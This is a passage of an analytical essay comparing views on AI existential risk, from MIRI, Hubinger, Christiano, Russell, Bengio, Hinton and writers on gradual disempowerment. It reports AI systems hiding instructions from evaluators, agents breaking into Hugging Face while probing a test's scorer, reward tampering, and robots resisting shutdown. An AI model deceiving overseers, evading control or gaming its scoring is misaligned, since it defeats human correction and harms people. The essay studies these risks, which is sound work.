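| Training by reward on long tasks in the world, which selects for agents that seek power | 20–25% | The most concerning, and barely tested yet |

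Hubinger does not add these figures up. Because the routes may overlap, his 2024 estimates would put the chance of at least one of them between 20% and 50%.

His second route starts with a model that has learned to predict human writing. Such a model can play many characters, and training by reward strengthens those that do well. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so the misaligned characters it produces tend to come from fiction, such as the computer that resorts to blackmail. A stronger model could play its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and that character might hide its aims far better.

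The third route is close to MIRI's argument. Running a business for years rewards an AI for gathering resources and influence, and an AI with lasting goals of its own has reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes those goals. Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance, while MIRI treats something very similar as the default.

### The case for working inside an AI company

A person who fears advanced AI can still have reasons to work for a company that builds it. Hubinger wants to test models on records of how the companies' own researchers use them, because such tests are harder for a model to distinguish from real use. He also wants the best available model to take over much of the alignment research. People outside the companies do not have these records and may not have access to that model.

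Christiano gave another reason in 2022. If someone built an aligned AI, it could make an unaligned one less dangerous by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up opportunities for growth that the unaligned system might have exploited. Competition is also a reason, because a company that stops does not stop its rivals. Not everyone who runs these companies thinks the danger is remote. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI at the company's fourth safety level could arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic associated that level with thresholds such as the ability to replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely.

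Yudkowsky and Soares object that such companies speed up the race they say they fear. They concede that the need to study real AI systems was a somewhat better excuse in 2015. But they argue in their supplement on racing ahead that existing models have now produced enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades, so anyone who built AI in order to study alignment has succeeded and can stop.

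Hubinger's memo partly supports them. He says that training on long tasks has not yet caused the problem he fears, but that researchers can probably begin to study it now by deliberately creating it in existing models. If so, they can do at least some of the work without building the next generation. The need for access to the newest models is then a weaker reason to build them than it first appears, and the case for building them has to rest more on competition.

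Competition gives a company a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to oppose a joint stop, and Amodei himself called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its pace. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a harsher conclusion, that companies that kept going were never building AI just for the sake of alignment. That does not follow, because a founder might start a company to study alignment and then continue for fear of rivals, and that fear might be correct.

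The two currents also address the public differently. In a review of the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes "incrementalists" who think that moderation preserves good relations with universities, industry and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might respond to somebody who states the danger bluntly. Alexander remarks that each side sincerely believes its message and also thinks it is better publicity.

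### Whether evidence from weaker systems carries over

In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that measurements are little use without a theory of what they mean. Their example is OceanGate, which took passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with sensors that measured strain in its hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Similarly, they note that in laboratory experiments researchers can sometimes induce AI systems to try to kill their operators, but nobody can tell how much the system is scheming and how much it is acting out the way it thinks an AI should behave.

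The story also supports a different lesson, that a warning can be useful before anyone fully understands the danger. In 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations told senior managers that the design was unsafe and that monitoring would not be enough, and the company fired him. It could have heeded his warning by not diving, which did not require a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls. Tests on weak AI systems might also provide useful warnings, even if nobody fully understands the results.

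Prosaic researchers hope to develop theory from experiments. They create "model organisms", named by analogy with the fruit flies biologists study. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how they produce misalignment in a real model under controlled conditions, find out how easily it arises, and measure whether remedies work. Christiano argued that researchers could study even deception in advance. He wrote that they would die if they failed to solve it, but that solving it would let them study whatever it had been hiding.

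Hubinger is more cautious about what the experiments have found so far, because the misaligned characters in them mostly state their reasoning openly and models are getting better at recognising tests. But he does let results change his mind. In 2023 he and his co-authors argued that a model trained only to predict would remain a predictor. This stayed true as models grew, so he lowered his estimate of the risk from that route.

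What would change MIRI's mind is less clear. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's record is impossible to assess because many of his predictions apply only at some later stage. He offered to make rival predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought would distinguish their views. A theory could be true of superintelligence and imply nothing about weaker systems, in which case the behaviour of today's models, good or bad, would not be evidence for or against it. But MIRI does cite bad behaviour, including an Anthropic experiment in which a model hid secret instructions from its evaluators. If that supports MIRI's theory, experiments in which training removes such behaviour should count a little against it.

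### How fast takeoff would be

Christiano thought AI would go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years rather than decades, with a real chance of months, but he rejected the idea of a sudden jump. He expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get gradually better at it. He thought that long before any system could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, weaker systems would have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. He also did not expect systems to hide their abilities while they waited for an opportunity, because developers reward impressive work and training would weed out any system that held back.

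MIRI points to Go, where AI went in a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won. Nobody can practise running a drug company that way. MIRI also expects weak AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, so the kind of system Christiano hoped for, superb at research but mediocre at manipulating people, remains possible.

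Shah and colleagues assume that AI will improve roughly continuously with the computing power and research effort put into it, which would let them test their methods as they go. Continuous progress can still be fast. If AI does more and more of the research, research effort could double every few months, and a safety team might see each step coming but not have time to respond.

### Whether there is one decisive attempt

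Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier tries.

Hubinger also accepts much of MIRI's premise. He calls for "one-shotting alignment", meaning a training process that researchers can trust to produce an aligned system even when they cannot reliably check the result. He suspects the strongest evidence for such a process will have to come from trying it on model organisms first. He thinks the problem could well be about as hard as the Apollo programme, a comparison that both sides can use. Apollo's engineers could not practise everything under the conditions of a real Moon landing, and they succeeded by testing what they could. But an AI system, unlike a rocket, might behave well in tests in order to be deployed.

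Christiano also argued that developers would keep training their systems as capabilities rose, so each system would differ only slightly from its predecessor and alignment would not have to hold through one large jump in intelligence. MIRI answers that a real opportunity to take over makes a situation fundamentally different. Two systems of nearly equal ability could behave differently if only the second could succeed in taking over.

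### Whether AI can help to align AI

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which planned to get AI to do much of the alignment research. The company disbanded the team ten months later, and one of the people behind it went to Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that Anthropic now seems to regard using AI for alignment research as a central part of its strategy.

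Christiano supported the idea by arguing that AI would be useful before it was catastrophically dangerous. Systems that could double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up alignment research. He thought people could check the results because in virtually every field it is much easier to verify an answer than to produce one. They could also train AI systems to raise objections to one another's proposals.

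Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could check an AI's plan for alignment. They think solving alignment probably requires a deep understanding of intelligence, and that a system with that understanding would be smart enough to deceive people. Developers who spotted a flaw in its plan could keep asking for new plans until they got one too complicated for them to find the flaw. They also argue that alignment researchers have not shown they can tell good plans from bad ones, even when humans write every plan, nobody is trying to trick anyone and there are years to think. The dispute between these two currents is some evidence for this, since people who have worked on alignment for many years disagree about which plans are hopeless.

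Hubinger calls handing alignment research over to AI a very good plan but warns against relying on it. People would have to align the automated researcher first, which might already require solving some of the hard problems, and a race might leave the researcher too little time to finish. He therefore also supports AI control, which means making it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage the research it does. Control may give people more time to get useful work out of a model they do not trust, though it does not make the model trustworthy.

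The answers to these four questions are related. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff has reason to expect many informative tests, small differences between one system and the next, and a long period in which AI is useful for research but not yet dangerous. A survey would probably find that the answers correlate even among people who had never met. Much of that correlation would reflect what Converse called logical constraint, and would not by itself be evidence of an ideology.

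### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2070. He put less weight than some earlier writers on an extremely rapid takeoff or on a single actor coming to dominate the world.

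| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, and that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
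| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Soares reviewed the argument and gave much higher figures.

If Soares were certain of the first, second and last premises and kept Carlsmith's other numbers, the total would only double, to about 10%. Any higher total requires higher probabilities for the three middle premises: that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, that dangerous ones do great damage after deployment, and that the damage becomes permanent disempowerment. Raising only the first of these three from 40% to certainty, and keeping Carlsmith's numbers for all the other premises, gives 13%. Raising the third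 to certainty as well gives 32%.

MIRI's published estimate of over 90% requires even more extreme inputs. It is conditional on there being no aggressive policy response and has no 2070 deadline, so it is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. But to reach 90% in six steps, a person has to give each step a little over 98% on average. Giving every step 90% would yield 53%.

A pessimist can fairly object that this format favours low totals. People hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 98%, so each extra step tends to lower the total. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, restates Carlsmith's argument with a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. A reader who added that claim as a seventh step at 80%, and changed nothing else, would cut the total by a fifth without having learned anything new.

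The steps also affect one another. If deployed systems had already done enormous damage by seeking power, a pessimist would conclude that alignment was hard and institutions were failing, and would raise the chance of permanent disempowerment. An optimist would lower that chance, expecting the damage to frighten governments into acting. They would be disagreeing about takeoff speed and whether people get a second attempt. The chance that safe systems are much harder to build depends more on whether training can fix a system's goals.

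### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, later reported that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

Someone who holds the MIRI view could compare the agents to Stockfish, but acting on more than a chessboard. The agents had a target, and they treated other people's property as an obstacle or a resource. Training had made them good at pursuing a score but had not made them care whose computers they used. The incident might also resemble the bang that OceanGate's passengers heard, a warning whose seriousness the makers could not judge because they did not understand their system well enough.

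An advocate of prosaic alignment could reply that the people involved found out, contained the agents and studied what had happened. The failure came before the critical try, and was of the kind Christiano expected researchers to learn from. The two lines of defence that Shah and colleagues propose would also separate the failure in the agents' training from the failure in their confinement, which should have held whatever the agents were trying to do. But Hubinger describes misbehaviour that investigators can trace as the easy version of the problem, and he expects more capable systems to hide theirs better.

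Both currents leave room for an incident like this one, so it does little to decide between them, though later work on it might do more. Researchers could reproduce the behaviour in a model organism, find training that removes it, and predict how the next, more capable agents will behave. If such predictions kept coming true as the agents improved, people would have better reason to trust experiments on weaker systems, although MIRI could still say that none of those agents had been in a position to take over. If the fix for each generation of agents failed on the next, prosaic alignment would be failing by its own standard.

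## The warnings of senior academic AI scientists

Hinton and Bengio spent most of their careers making neural networks work, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. All three were famous in the field long before they began warning about it. They now agree that AI could escape human control, but each stresses a different problem. Russell objects to giving AI systems fixed objectives, Bengio objects to making them agents at all, and Hinton worries about advantages that digital minds have over biological ones.

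### Russell and the off switch

Russell's own textbook taught the usual view of AI, in which a designer gives a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell thinks this becomes dangerous once machines are capable, because people cannot write down everything they care about. He argues that even a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

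In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, had already worked out how such uncertainty would affect the coffee problem, in which a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The robot in the paper can act at once without a human check, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives a person the chance to switch it off.

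Suppose a household robot could dig up an old flower bed and plant vegetables. It estimates a 70% chance that its owner would like this, which would be worth 10 points to her, and a 30% chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −20. Digging at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot waits for her decision, and she knows what she wants, she will let it dig in the first case and switch it off in the second. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, so a robot trying to benefit its owner will let her switch it off.

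| Robot's estimate that the owner would like the plan | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The bottom row shows the traditional machine, which treats its objective as known. It never gains by waiting for its owner, and it loses by waiting if the owner is fallible. The robot in the middle row will bypass the switch if its owner errs more than about 2% of the time, while the one in the top row will do so only above about 46%.

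Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the button carrying information about what the person wants, so a robot has no reason to allow lightning to switch it off at random. A robot also should not always defer to people. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

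The main objection is that a robot that watched people for years would become less uncertain about what they want, until it resembled the bottom row of the table. Yudkowsky calls this problem "fully updated deference". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot has less incentive to allow the switch if it is too certain what people want and regards them as irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the button is the only source of information in their model. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself.

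Russell's side can reply that a robot which had correctly learned what people want would have little need for an off switch. The danger comes from a robot that is confident and wrong, so designers should make it represent its uncertainty accurately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that too much uncertainty makes the robot useless, and that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

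This is sensible advice, but nobody knows how to follow it with a large language model. The robot in the theorem already has the right goal, to do what is best for the person, and only has to learn what that is. The theorem therefore does not address MIRI's complaint that developers cannot reliably give a machine any goal.

### What changed in 2023

Russell was warning about superintelligence in public by 2014. Hinton and Bengio date their own alarm to 2023.

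When Hinton left Google that May, he told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He had long assumed that making artificial networks more like brains would improve them. Large language models made him suspect that artificial networks already had a better way of learning than brains, because they had far fewer connections but held far more general knowledge than any one person.

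After ChatGPT appeared, Bengio came to think that human-level AI might be years away instead of decades or centuries. He had come across arguments about losing control of AI before, and in August 2023 he wrote on his blog about why researchers like him had found them easy to set aside. One reason he gave was that they wanted to feel good about their work. He has also said that he began to wonder what sort of life his young grandson would have.

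In their own recollections, the men agree that they were moved mainly by how soon machines might surpass people. The arguments about why such machines would be hard to control were already old.

### Bengio's scientist without goals

Speaking at the United Nations in September 2026, Bengio said that serious AI risk requires three conditions at once: a system must have a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Cybersecurity and human monitoring address the third condition. Bengio thinks people need both but cannot rely on them forever, because a capable enough system will get past them, perhaps by persuading a person instead of breaking into a computer. He proposes building systems that have no goals of their own.

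*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. It argues that AI companies are rushing to build agency into general-purpose systems before anyone knows how to set those goals safely. One danger it describes is reward tampering, in which a sufficiently capable AI seizes control of the scoring used to train it and gives itself the maximum score. The AI would then have a reason to stop people from ever taking back control. Because the likelihood of such a catastrophe is unknown and the harm would be extreme, the paper invokes the precautionary principle, which scientists have applied to risky experiments on viruses.

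Their alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Suppose many websites claim that a certain pill cures insomnia. A chatbot trained to imitate people learns to make the same claim. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why the websites make the claim. The pill might work, or its manufacturer might have paid for the websites.

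A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. For example, its election forecast may change the result if voters trust it. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because more computation should bring it closer to the single correct solution to its training problem.

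One objection is that companies will build agents anyway because they are more useful. A user could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would make the most money and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail on other companies' agents. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. If the limit were one in ten thousand and the estimate three in a thousand, the agent could not proceed, regardless of how good its reasons sounded.

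That reply answers much of the objection, since companies could keep their agents and would only have to accept a veto. But someone would have to make them accept it, and the veto's reliability depends on probability estimates that will be hardest to trust for actions unlike any that people have taken before. A system trained to predict might also acquire goals anyway, though Hubinger has lowered his estimate of the risk from models trained only to predict text, which is mildly encouraging.

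The 2025 paper is a research plan, and in June of that year Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to carry it out. He also hopes for political solutions. In a February 2026 interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, as with nuclear weapons. He also complained that people pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians against their opponents. Making every AI a harmless scientist would not remove those dangers.

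### Hinton's digital minds

Developers can load a neural network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, onto thousands of machines, let each copy learn from different data, and then average the changes across all the copies. If a thousand copies each read a thousand different books, they can all learn from a million. People cannot do this because what a person learns depends on the wiring of one brain. They have to share knowledge in sentences, which Hinton estimates carry about a hundred bits each, while the copies can exchange trillions of bits. A digital mind can also outlive its hardware if someone keeps the weights.

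Copying helps explain how AI could surpass people, but to explain why it would turn against them, Hinton relies on the familiar argument that survival and control are useful for almost any goal.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that trying to keep a superintelligence submissive would not work. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore argued that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than they were.

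Hinton admits that nobody knows how to give an AI maternal feelings. Rewarding an AI for caring behaviour would not guarantee that it cared. But Hinton argues that it must be possible to create such feelings, because evolution did. He adds that an AI with real maternal feelings would not want to lose them, just as most mothers would not.

Evolution is awkward evidence here, because MIRI uses it to show how badly a training process can miss its target. The existence of mothers shows that a mind can care for a weaker one, but not that developers can produce such a mind on purpose. If an AI would resist losing its instincts, it might also resist having them corrected, so developers would need to get them right before the AI became too powerful to change.

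Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed for another reason at the same conference. She wanted AI that preserved human dignity and agency. Even a loving mother makes decisions for her baby, so an AI that treated people this way could limit their agency. Hinton could reply that this is the best arrangement available if superintelligence is coming, but he also thinks people should slow its arrival.

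Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, a figure that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton replied in October 2026 that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a precise probability before acting, but a weaker one to Huang, who objected that Hinton had no scientific basis for the 10%. People who expect AI to cure diseases would add that forgoing AI means forgoing those cures.

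A month later he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of extinction and that people were putting far too little effort into learning to share the planet with a superintelligence. He was glad that Anthropic warns about the dangers but unconvinced by the argument that it should keep going in case China gets there first.

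### Joint statements and the international report

Since 2023, some Western and Chinese scientists have tried to agree on which dangers of AI to fear, without agreeing on the reasons. Bengio and Russell convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety near Oxford in October 2023, together with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a list of red lines. They said no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about what it can do. In Venice that September, participants proposed international preparations for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for measures to keep advanced AI under human control.

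A person can sign such a list without having an opinion about fixed objectives, agency or digital minds. That makes agreement easier, but the signatures are little evidence of what each person thinks causes the risk. Yao's participation in the dialogues shows that the concern reaches well beyond the internet forums where much of the early debate took place, since he won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation. But the convenors chose whom to invite, so the dialogues can't show how common the concern is among Chinese scientists.

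Many of the same people wrote a paper for the journal *Science* in May 2024. Its authors include Hinton, Yao and Russell (University of Oxford, 2024). When it came out, Russell complained that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies".

The International AI Safety Report instead summarises the evidence and describes where experts disagree. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

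am730's *2026 年《國際人工智能安全報告》勾勒快速變革與新興風險* (2026), a Chinese-language press release, explains who was involved in the 2026 edition. The British government commissioned it, more than a hundred independent experts contributed, and over thirty countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report does not recommend specific policies. In an earlier edition, DSIT, the British department for science and technology, printed a disclaimer that the contents did not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any of the governments.

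Bengio is the chair, so the disclaimer applies to him too. When he argued for an international agreement in the February interview, he was speaking as a researcher. This separation lets people who disagree with him work on the report, and it means nobody should cite the report as his position. One weakness of the method is that "some experts" could mean five people or fifty, so readers learn which opinions exist but not how many people hold each one.

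### A joint paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warned that AI could soon speed up its own development. Hinton and Bengio are among its listed authors, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the economist Anton Korinek and Hilary Greaves, a philosopher known for defending longtermism. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) says the paper came from a programme at Cambridge and that its authors wrote in a personal capacity.

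Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. The scientists argue that if AI could do that work at an expert level, one company might run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Those systems would build better AI, which would do better research.

Whether this feedback speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research, which economists write as *r*. It is usually defined as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of total research requires twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, the AI workforce becomes about 2.8 times as productive during one doubling, so the next takes about 70% as long. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce becomes only 1.6 times as productive, and the next doubling takes about 23% longer.

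董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that Hinton and his co-authors cite central estimates of *r*, the returns to AI research, between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of the field. If returns stayed that high after full automation, within about a year and a half AI could be advancing ten times as fast as it does now.

*"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that the authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because of possible shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. For example, a million AI systems doing research might spend much of their time waiting for the same chips. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers and found academics more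 sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, so Hinton and Bengio are not typical of academics on this point.

The paper brings together concerns that usually belong to different schools of thought. It warns that superintelligent systems could escape human control and marginalise humanity. It also warns that a company or government with a decisive lead could erode checks and balances, and that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict. People worried about either danger can support its proposals to place auditors inside AI companies, make those companies report how much research they have automated, and develop ways to shut down high-stakes experiments.

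The paper also lists a speed limit on capabilities and agreements between countries to slow down if needed. It supports having the means to slow AI development, whereas MIRI would use them now. Still, people who build frontier AI and people who want it slowed down have endorsed the same precautions, so in this group at least, a person's view of the danger does not determine which precautions they will support.

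### Ties to effective altruism and the rationalists

These scientists have closer ties to the older AI safety community than their careers suggest. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the US National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy also gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to launch Russell's research centre at Berkeley. LawZero's early backers included the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a former donor to Yudkowsky's institute, along with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

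They share arguments as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the problem of self-preservation from a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, and they present their game as an alternative to earlier work on shutdown by Soares, Yudkowsky and others. Bengio and colleagues cite Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith. The September paper takes up I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which effective altruists had also been studying. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a report by Forethought on preparing for such an explosion. Forethought is a research organisation whose staff include William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. Hinton wrote in October 2026 that the idea was old, but that more frontier researchers now thought it might happen soon.

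Money is a poor explanation of why the three men became worried. Russell was warning in public before Open Philanthropy's grant, Bengio changed his mind two years before LawZero existed, and Hinton gave up a job at Google. Funding may have had more influence on which ideas got the staff and time to develop. Their remedies are also distinctive. Scientist AI draws on Bengio's expertise in probabilistic deep learning, and Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts was not a standard rationalist idea.

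So when all three say that a capable AI would resist being switched off, their agreement is closer to three experienced reviewers accepting an argument others had made than to three independent discoveries of the same danger. For Hinton and Bengio, accepting it meant doubting the value of their own life's work. Other experts have rejected the argument, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on the same kind of networks. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that LeCun took no part in the September paper.

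## Arguments that the danger lies in institutions, power and competition

Russell, Bengio and Hinton have all looked for ways to make an AI system safe for people. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, who worked at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, and David Krueger argued that even if someone found a way to make one system serve one person, a society of many people and many systems could still be in danger.

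### Many owners and many machines

Critch and Krueger use the term "single/single delegation" for the simple case in which one person or organisation hands a task to one AI system. Most technical safety research at the time dealt with this case, but Critch and Krueger give four reasons why it would not last. Outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also sell copies, and rival laboratories would try to build their own systems. Success with one user and one system would therefore soon lead to many systems serving different people.

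Each system might do exactly what its owner wanted and still produce a disaster in combination with the others. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause a sudden, steep fall in share prices, without any of them having to depart from its instructions. Critch and Krueger concluded that progress in safety research on single/single delegation, in which one AI system serves one person or organisation, can do harm because it lets companies release systems before anyone has studied how they behave together.

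They also imagined idealistic founders setting up companies run entirely by AI, at first in finance or logistics and later in mining, drilling and forestry. If such companies could supply one another with everything they needed, people would have nothing left to bargain with. The companies' pollution or use of resources might then make the Earth unlivable, and no single developer would be responsible.

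Critch and Krueger did not predict that this would happen. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent, because countries agreed to stop making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They asked researchers to prepare for many systems in advance because people cannot learn from their own extinction. But in 2024, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction (quoted in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

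### How an economy, a culture and a state could stop needing people

Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, which describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to seize power. They argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever functioned without human work and thought.

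In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A person can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its employees will lose business to one that replaces them. Managers will also hand decisions to AI, because waiting for a human to approve each one is slow. Employers and young people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which will speed up the replacement. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, most households will lose their spending power along with their jobs.

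People could become much richer during part of this process. Suppose households receive all of an economy's income of 100 and spend 30 on food, housing and energy. AI makes the economy ten times larger, but the households' share falls to a fifth, so they receive 200. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people have more money but much less say in what the economy produces. Now suppose AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until the same necessities cost 300. The households may still have excellent entertainment, because AI would make cognitive work cheap, but they can no longer afford to live, which is absolute disempowerment.

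The warning might also come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so for some years workers would have good evidence that the pessimists were wrong.

One reply is that people could live on shares in AI companies instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats did not starve, so their history is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

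The argument about culture starts with the idea that beliefs and customs compete to spread. Some harmful ones succeed, but beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of what circulates could remove this limit, because an ideology could spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even another company's model will now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. AI companies usually modify their products to prevent this, so Sydney is also an example of people correcting a problem.

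States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers reasons to educate them and grant them rights. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be able to do the same. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they might refuse to shoot. Automated police would not refuse, and might predict a protest early enough to prevent it. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain those laws to them.

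Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which shows that established institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that would not need its citizens for this work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution corrects another, as people usually expect, it can gain power over the people it protects. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would protect households from the market, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the state protected people from manipulative AI content, it would likewise gain power over what they read.

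Their proposals include tracking AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and making democratic processes faster. They expect limits on AI's influence to work only temporarily, because a country that gave up some of AI's benefits to keep its people in charge could fall behind. Eventually, the strongest economies could be those where people had the least power. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

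### Collapse after many smaller failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risks. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

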